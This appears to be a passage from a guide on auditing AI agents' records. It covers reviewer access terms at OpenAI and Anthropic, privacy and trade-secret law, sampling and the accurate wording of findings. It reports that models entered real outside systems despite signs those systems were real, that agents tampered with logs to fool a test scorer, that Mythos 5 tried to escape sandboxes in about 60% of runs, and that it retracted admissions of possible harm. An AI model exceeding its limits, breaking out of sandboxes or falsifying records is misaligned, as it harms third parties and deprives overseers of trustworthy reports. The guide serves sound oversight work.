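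OpenAI let outsiders read its records in private. METR and Redwood Research first spent two days on its premises, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. METR received over a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

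OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, although it agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work. When OpenAI removed something, the two sides tried to agree on wording that told readers so. METR stated at the front of the report that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had redacted "no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

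METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased others and marked them with curly brackets. OpenAI also had METR replace part of one agent's name, which became "PHASEONE[big]", but readers can still follow that agent through the report. The removal of some context about how the main model was trained and used matters more, because that context may help explain why the agents behaved as they did, though that question was already outside the agreed scope.

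In a parallel letter to OpenAI, Casar (2026) objected that "Providing hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release" and that the investigators could examine only a limited period. Both objections were valid. He also criticised both companies for being less open than the members had requested, in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

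Publishing the transcripts would have had serious drawbacks, though. They describe ways into another company's systems and a working method for faking tool results. Few members of the public could afford to analyse them either, since they are so long that METR used about $400,000 worth of free model credits to do so. A longer private investigation with a wider scope would have answered much of Casar's complaint without making the transcripts public.

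METR disclosed that its staff knew a report could discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions and took no payment from OpenAI apart from the free credits. But an investigator that needs the company to invite it back has a reason to be lenient, and a redaction statement cannot remove that reason.

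Reviewers and companies have argued over these terms in private too. According to Reuters reporting in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The information a company most wants to protect can be what shows how risky a model is. Experts also questioned how independent the reviewers could be when the companies choose them.

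Anthropic announced better terms for METR on 15 October. The table compares them with METR's terms at OpenAI and its terms for reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report.

| | OpenAI, July–August | Anthropic's August risk report | Anthropic, announced in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six days on site, over a thousand transcripts | The internal risk report only | Six METR staff with company hardware, office space and access to internal systems |
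| Unavailable | The main model, events outside the agreed dates, direct access to systems | Everything else | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part | No veto on findings; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |

METR published its review of the risk report on 20 October, five days after the announcement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during its publication review. That is reassuring about this document, but if a company can veto reviews, a run of approving ones may include only those it let through. The new terms remove the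 veto, and that change matters more than how often Anthropic used it.

The ban on customer data protects people who never agreed to let METR read their conversations. But if an agent harmed a customer, the ban may also prevent METR from seeing the best record of it. A reviewer in this position could ask Anthropic's staff to look up specific cases, and should then report that the staff looked them up.

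NDTV describes three tiers of outside reviewers at Anthropic. Reviewers in the lowest tier, which currently includes the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is in the top tier. Anyone who cites an "independent review" of a company's agents should find out which terms applied.

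A separate agreement from September covers METR's eight-week investigation of the four hacking incidents. METR does not appear to have published any findings from the investigation by 20 October, so it is too early to tell how well the agreement's terms work.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

A copyright case in New York is the largest test so far of how to weigh random sampling against privacy. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI, partly over claims that ChatGPT reproduces their articles. They wanted records of users' conversations to find out how often it does so. The case concerns text, but a dispute over who may read records of tool actions would be much the same.

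The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a random 20 million with identifying details removed. After the publishers accepted, OpenAI proposed to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. It argued that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case, and that users had not expected lawyers to read their conversations.

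In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She reasoned that conversations without copied articles could still bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. For privacy, she relied on the reduction from tens of billions of stored conversations to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting who may see the logs and how they may use them. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026 and rejected the argument that a court must choose the least intrusive way to obtain evidence.

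The publishers had the better argument about method, because OpenAI, the defendant, would have designed the search. If the publishers had received only the matches, they would also have had to trust OpenAI's count of everything else.

But the size of the sample is harder to justify. If OpenAI's figure is right, at most 100 conversations in every million are relevant. At that rate, the full sample would contain about 2,000 relevant conversations, and the Wilson interval would put the true rate between 96 and 104 per million. A random sample of 200,000 would contain about 20, for a range of 65 to 154 per million. The estimate would be much less precise, but the smaller sample would have left out 99% of the conversations. The publishers might still need the larger sample to compare individual newspapers or to find rare cases of long copied passages.

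Removing names from conversations isn't enough to make them anonymous, because people paste in their CVs and describe their illnesses. Removing names didn't make AOL's search records anonymous either. But AOL put its records on the open internet, whereas the ChatGPT logs go to lawyers and experts whom a judge can punish for misusing them. Restricting who reads the records can make up for imperfect redaction, and a reviewer without a court order can get some of the same protection from a contract.

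Tool-action samples would make this harder. The judges gave weight to the fact that users had voluntarily sent their messages to OpenAI, but the company whose database Opus 4.7 entered had not sent Anthropic anything.

### The law on confidential records

In the EU, the shop's transcripts fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) because they contain information about identifiable people. The shop needs a legal basis for sharing them and may share only what the purpose requires. If a reviewer works on the shop's behalf and follows its instructions, Article 28 requires a contract between them. A reviewer who decides alone what to examine and why will usually have separate duties under the GDPR.

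Pseudonyms reduce these duties but do not necessarily end them. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. It remains personal data for the organisation that can reverse the pseudonyms, which must still tell people who receives their data. The shop's privacy notice should therefore mention outside reviewers. A reviewer should not assume that the customers' messages stop being personal data under this ruling, since people often identify themselves in what they write.

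Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and others involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential, including trade secrets and source code. They may request only strictly necessary data, and must secure it adequately and delete it when they no longer need it. Secrecy is therefore a weaker reason for a company to refuse a request under the Act than to refuse a journalist's request. An auditor the shop hires privately has no such statutory duty and needs a confidentiality agreement.

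Trade-secret law gives companies a legitimate reason to ask for that agreement. Under the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, information is a trade secret only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that emailed its agent's instructions to a reviewer without conditions could weaken its claim that they are trade secrets. But this argument covers the company's own secrets. A victim's name or a record of harm to a customer isn't a trade secret merely because it is in the company's logs.

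The Directive also protects people who reveal a trade secret to expose misconduct in the public interest. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A confidentiality agreement can still deter people from giving warnings that others need. According to *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), agreements in Project Glasswing, an Anthropic cybersecurity programme, had stopped participants from sharing information about critical vulnerabilities. Anthropic removed the restriction after Gottheimer raised it.

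### Agreeing access before records move

The shop and the reviewer should settle the terms before the reviewer draws the sample. If they negotiate afterwards, the owner already knows which refunds are embarrassing and can argue for redactions that hide them. This order of work suits a small review:

1. The reviewer writes down the question and the fields needed to answer it. To check that staff approved refunds above €50, the reviewer needs amounts, times, approvals and refund identifiers, but no customers' names.
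2. The shop describes what confidential material those records contain, without sending any.
3. They choose a method for each field and try it on a refund from the payment firm's test account. The reviewer checks that the redacted transcript still matches the redacted export.
4. They agree who may read the records, where the reviewer will keep them, when the reviewer will delete them, and how quickly each side must report a leak.
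5. They settle publication. The shop can correct facts and request redactions within a fixed time, say two weeks, but it cannot veto the finding. It must give a reason for each redaction, and the reviewer can tell readers where one remains in dispute.
6. They list the exceptions to confidentiality. The reviewer may warn someone in danger, tell a software supplier about an unfixed weakness and answer a lawful demand from a court or regulator.
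7. The reviewer draws the sample. The shop saves untouched originals, cancels any live keys it finds in them, and redacts a copy under the agreed rules.
8. The shop gives the reviewer a list of every redaction, with the field and the reason. The reviewer then picks the records to compare with their originals.

Software can replace the names and numbers in 100 refunds, but someone has to read the free text in the customers' messages, which is most of the work. The shop should keep the originals and the table of pseudonyms until the time for disputing the finding has passed, so that someone can check a contested redaction. The reviewer's copy can be deleted sooner.

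If the shop refuses to share approvals at all, the reviewer can decline the work or limit it to a narrower question, such as whether the refunds took place. The reviewer should not accept the records and hope to get the approvals later, because the shop has little reason to provide them once the review is under way.

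## Writing the finding

The shop's reviewer has matched 100 refund calls with the payment firm's export, read 100 address changes, traced a lost parcel and rerun one conversation. An insurer or a regulator will probably read only the written finding, so each sentence has to be accurate when read without the records.

### A scale of claims

A finding can include five kinds of claim about an agent's actions, and each needs its own evidence. The examples come from the invented shop.

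| Claim | Least evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can call the tool | One transcript with a valid call, even a staged or simulated one | "The agent can request a refund." |
| The agent produced this effect | The transcript and the matching receiving-side record | "On 14 May the agent refunded €40 on order 2093." |
| The agent does this at about this rate | A random sample from a complete list, with a range | "Between 2% and 11% of the quarter's refunds went to the wrong customer." |
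| This harm followed from the effect | A record of the harm, usually from the person harmed, and records that show how the effect led to it | "The parcel went to a stranger because the agent had changed the address." |
| This made the agent act | Repeated reruns with and without the suspected cause | "Without this sentence, the agent refunded far less often in this conversation." |

Reviewers often overstate a result by choosing the wrong tense or verb. "The agent refunds customers without a photo" describes a habit, so it makes a claim about how often the agent does this. If the reviewer has found only one such refund, the sentence needs the past tense and a date. Verbs such as "believed", "tried" and "wanted" make claims about why the agent acted. A reviewer who has only the transcript can report what the model wrote, but not that the model believed it.

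### The shop agent's finding

The middle column of this table, read from top to bottom, is the reviewer's complete finding. The results are invented.

| Careless version | Sound version | Error in the careless version |
|---|---|---|
| "We audited the shop's AI agent." | "The reviewer drew 100 of the agent's 2,400 refund calls and 100 of its 600 address changes at random from April to June. The review did not cover emails or order look-ups." | Leaves out the period, the tools and the sample size |
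| "98% of refunds were correct." | "For 98 of the 100 refund calls, the payment firm's export matched the transcript." | A match shows what happened to the money, not whether the customer was owed it |
| "The agent mishandled 48 refunds." | "Two calls did not match, and neither has an explanation yet. The 95% range for the quarter is 0.6% to 7.0%, or 13 to 168 of the 2,400 calls." | Presents an estimate as a count, and blames the agent for mismatches that the export or a staff member may have caused |
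| "The agent does not make unauthorised address changes." | "The reviewer found no unauthorised change among the 100 sampled. At 95% confidence, up to 16 of the quarter's 600 could still be unauthorised." | Extends a clean sample to every address change |
| "The review cleared the agent over the lost parcel." | "After a complaint, the reviewer found that the agent had entered a stranger's address on a customer's order. The warehouse had already printed the correct label, and the courier scanned that label, so the change did not cause the loss." | Hides the agent's mistake |
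| "A customer tricked the agent into paying €40." | "The agent refunded €40 after a customer wrote that a colleague had approved it. It issued a refund in 41 of 50 reruns of that conversation, and in 3 of 50 without the sentence." | Assumes that the customer lied, which reruns cannot show |
| "We independently verified all results." | "The refund records came from the payment firm. The transcripts and address records came from the shop." | Hides which results depend on the party under review |

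If the owner objects to the range of 13 to 168 and asks for a single number, the best estimate is 48. But a sample of 100 is too small to distinguish 48 from 20 or 120, and anyone who planned around 48 might find three times as many.

The finding should report the lost parcel next to the result of the address sample. The reviewer learned of the wrong address from a complaint, so it doesn't count towards the sample's rate. But someone who read only the sample result might conclude that there were no unauthorised changes that quarter, when the reviewer knew of one.

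The owner may also want a line for the shop's website. "An independent review found no unauthorised address changes" would be true only of the sample. The reviewer should write the summary as carefully as the finding, such as "Two of 100 sampled refund calls remain unexplained, and a complaint revealed one wrong address change outside the sample." The publication terms can require the shop to quote it in full.

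### How Anthropic revised its July claim

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic judged its first three hacking incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models' instructions ruled out internet access, and Anthropic argued that the models had "arguably reasonably" believed the real systems were simulated.

That was a claim about what made the models act, based mainly on what they had written in their reasoning. The same post contained evidence against it. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then argued itself back to the idea that it was in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and carried on. Anthropic promised to update the post if details changed, but it presented its account of what the models believed as fact.

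A month later, Anthropic used more careful language, which suited a preliminary investigation. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it named two alignment problems alongside the security failure and wrote that the models "may have interpreted" the evidence in a way that preserved their belief. It also listed questions it had not fully answered, including whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real.

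In September, Anthropic withdrew the July reading. It now thought that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated. The reruns contributed to this change, as did the separate instances of Mythos 5 that had recognised the same tool results as real. Two other findings pointed the same way:

- **Contradictory answers.** Anthropic asked Mythos 5 why it was continuing after it had admitted some chance of real harm. In 56% of cases the model took back the admission, and in only 7% did it stop or limit what it was doing.
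- **Internal signals.** Researchers used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into written explanations. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them (19%) the tool's explanations indicated that it was real.

The internal signals are the weakest evidence because the tool used to interpret them can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive. None of the evidence proves that Mythos 5 knew it was attacking real systems. Anthropic's new term, "biased reasoning", is therefore better than "believed" because it describes how the model handled evidence without implying what the model knew. Anthropic still considers the misconfiguration the immediate cause of the incidents, but no longer uses it to play down the models' behaviour.

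On the evidence it had in July, Anthropic could have written something like this:

> We told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. In their written reasoning, the models mostly treated the systems they reached as part of the exercise, although all three also noted signs that some were real. We have not tested whether this reasoning explains what they did, so we don't yet know how much the models' own tendencies contributed.

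Anthropic began the review only a week before publishing, which is a good reason for not having run the experiments. But it doesn't justify stating a conclusion that those experiments would test, and the narrower wording would have taken no longer to write.

The July post also said Anthropic had found the incidents "after reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs". Readers could easily think a person had examined every run, but AI agents had done the search. The post could have prepared readers for the fourth incident by saying, "An automated search of 141,006 runs found three incidents, and we have not measured how many it misses."

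Anthropic handled smaller errors better. On 10 September it added a dated note to its new post saying that the harmful package had been online for less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, and that the internal research model had entered one neighbouring system, not several. Anyone who had quoted the earlier version could see what to correct. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* suggests labelling claims that may change in this way as confirmed, assessed, unknown or corrected. An assessed claim is an interpretation and needs a named source and the evidence behind it. In July, the misconfiguration was confirmed and the models' beliefs were at most assessed.

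### Missing, redacted and selected records

When records are missing, the finding should identify them and state what the reviewer cannot conclude without them. For example, it could say, "The log does not include approvals, so the review could not determine whether staff approved refunds above €50." Writing "The review found no unapproved refunds" would be true but misleading, because it suggests that the reviewer was able to check. For missing transcripts, the finding should give their number, the shop's explanation and the range of fault rates that remain possible without them.

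Readers also tend to assume that a reviewer has approved anything the review doesn't criticise. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* avoids this problem. It covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and a staff survey, and it states that METR had not reviewed whether leaving out this evidence was appropriate. When METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, it had seen the unredacted text and judged the redactions justified on balance.

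Redaction can leave a reviewer confident in a conclusion that readers cannot check. On 5 November 2026, METR published two documents about Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR could say that it had described every redaction that was important to its conclusions. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but reported that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

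ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the main result, that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, but the redactions are a significant problem here because METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot test whether another one fits better. Anyone who cites the result should therefore write that METR reached it from evidence that it mostly could not publish.

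The shop's reviewer can be just as specific in a smaller review: "The shop masked the customer's message in 12 of the 100 conversations, so I cannot tell whether the agent had grounds for those refunds."

If the party under review chose the records, the finding should not give a percentage. "The agent refunded the right amount in all 20 conversations that the shop selected" shows that the agent can issue correct refunds. "100% accurate in 20 tests" describes the same conversations but implies a rate. The finding should start with the source of the records. Jurkovic and colleagues open their review by stating that it drew solely on Anthropic's internal risk report and was "relatively lightweight".

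The reviewer should also disclose when a conclusion depends on records that the agent could have changed. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research found that agents had tried to tamper with logs as part of their efforts to trick the test's scorer. The reviewer could write "This conclusion rests on transcripts alone" so that readers know nobody has checked it against an outside record.

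### Clean results and the word "safe"

A clean sample supports a statement only about the faults the reviewer looked for, in the actions on the list, during the period covered. It does not show that the agent is safe. If no customer tried to deceive the agent in any of the 100 sampled address changes, the clean result is almost no evidence about how the agent handles fraud. The reruns give a reason to worry about fraud, because the agent issued refunds based on an approval it had not checked. Even if the reviewer had read all 600 address changes and found no fault, the result would cover only that quarter, with that model and those instructions.

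A report of "no evidence" is only as informative as the search behind it. In August, METR wrote that after an "initial scan" of its own evaluations it "currently" had no evidence of agents hacking third parties. The quoted words rightly mark the result as provisional. The statement didn't include the number of transcripts or the method, so readers would need the more detailed update METR promised to judge the result.

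Anthropic gave more detail in its August post. It had run automated monitors over recent internal tests of unreleased models and found no case in which a model broke out of the company's own sandbox, the isolated environment for running tests, to reach forbidden outside resources. It added that models had used various misconfigurations, none of which led to a compromise of outside systems. Readers can tell what Anthropic searched and what it was looking for, and mentioning the misconfigurations keeps the statement from implying that the monitors found no problems. The statement would be stronger with an estimate of how much the monitors miss.

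Clean results also mislead when one sentence covers several kinds of effect. Hugging Face found that the intruding agents had not shipped any unauthorised software through its systems, but *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that they had obtained write permissions. Access, modification and publication each need a separate sentence. At the shop, the finding "the agent sent no customer's address to a stranger" does not show whether the agent looked up addresses it did not need.

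One reassurance in Anthropic's September post goes further than its evidence. Anthropic wrote that the misbehaviour in its incidents was unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But it also tested its models on simulated software, data and infrastructure tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a sandbox, and Mythos 5 tried to do so in about 60% of runs. The reassurance could still be right if such tasks are rare in practice, but Anthropic said of its simulated hacking exercise that it did not know how often such conditions arise in deployment. This sentence would fit the evidence: "In simulated coding tasks that it could not complete within its limits, Mythos 5 tried to get past them in about 60% of runs, and we do not know how often ordinary users set such tasks."
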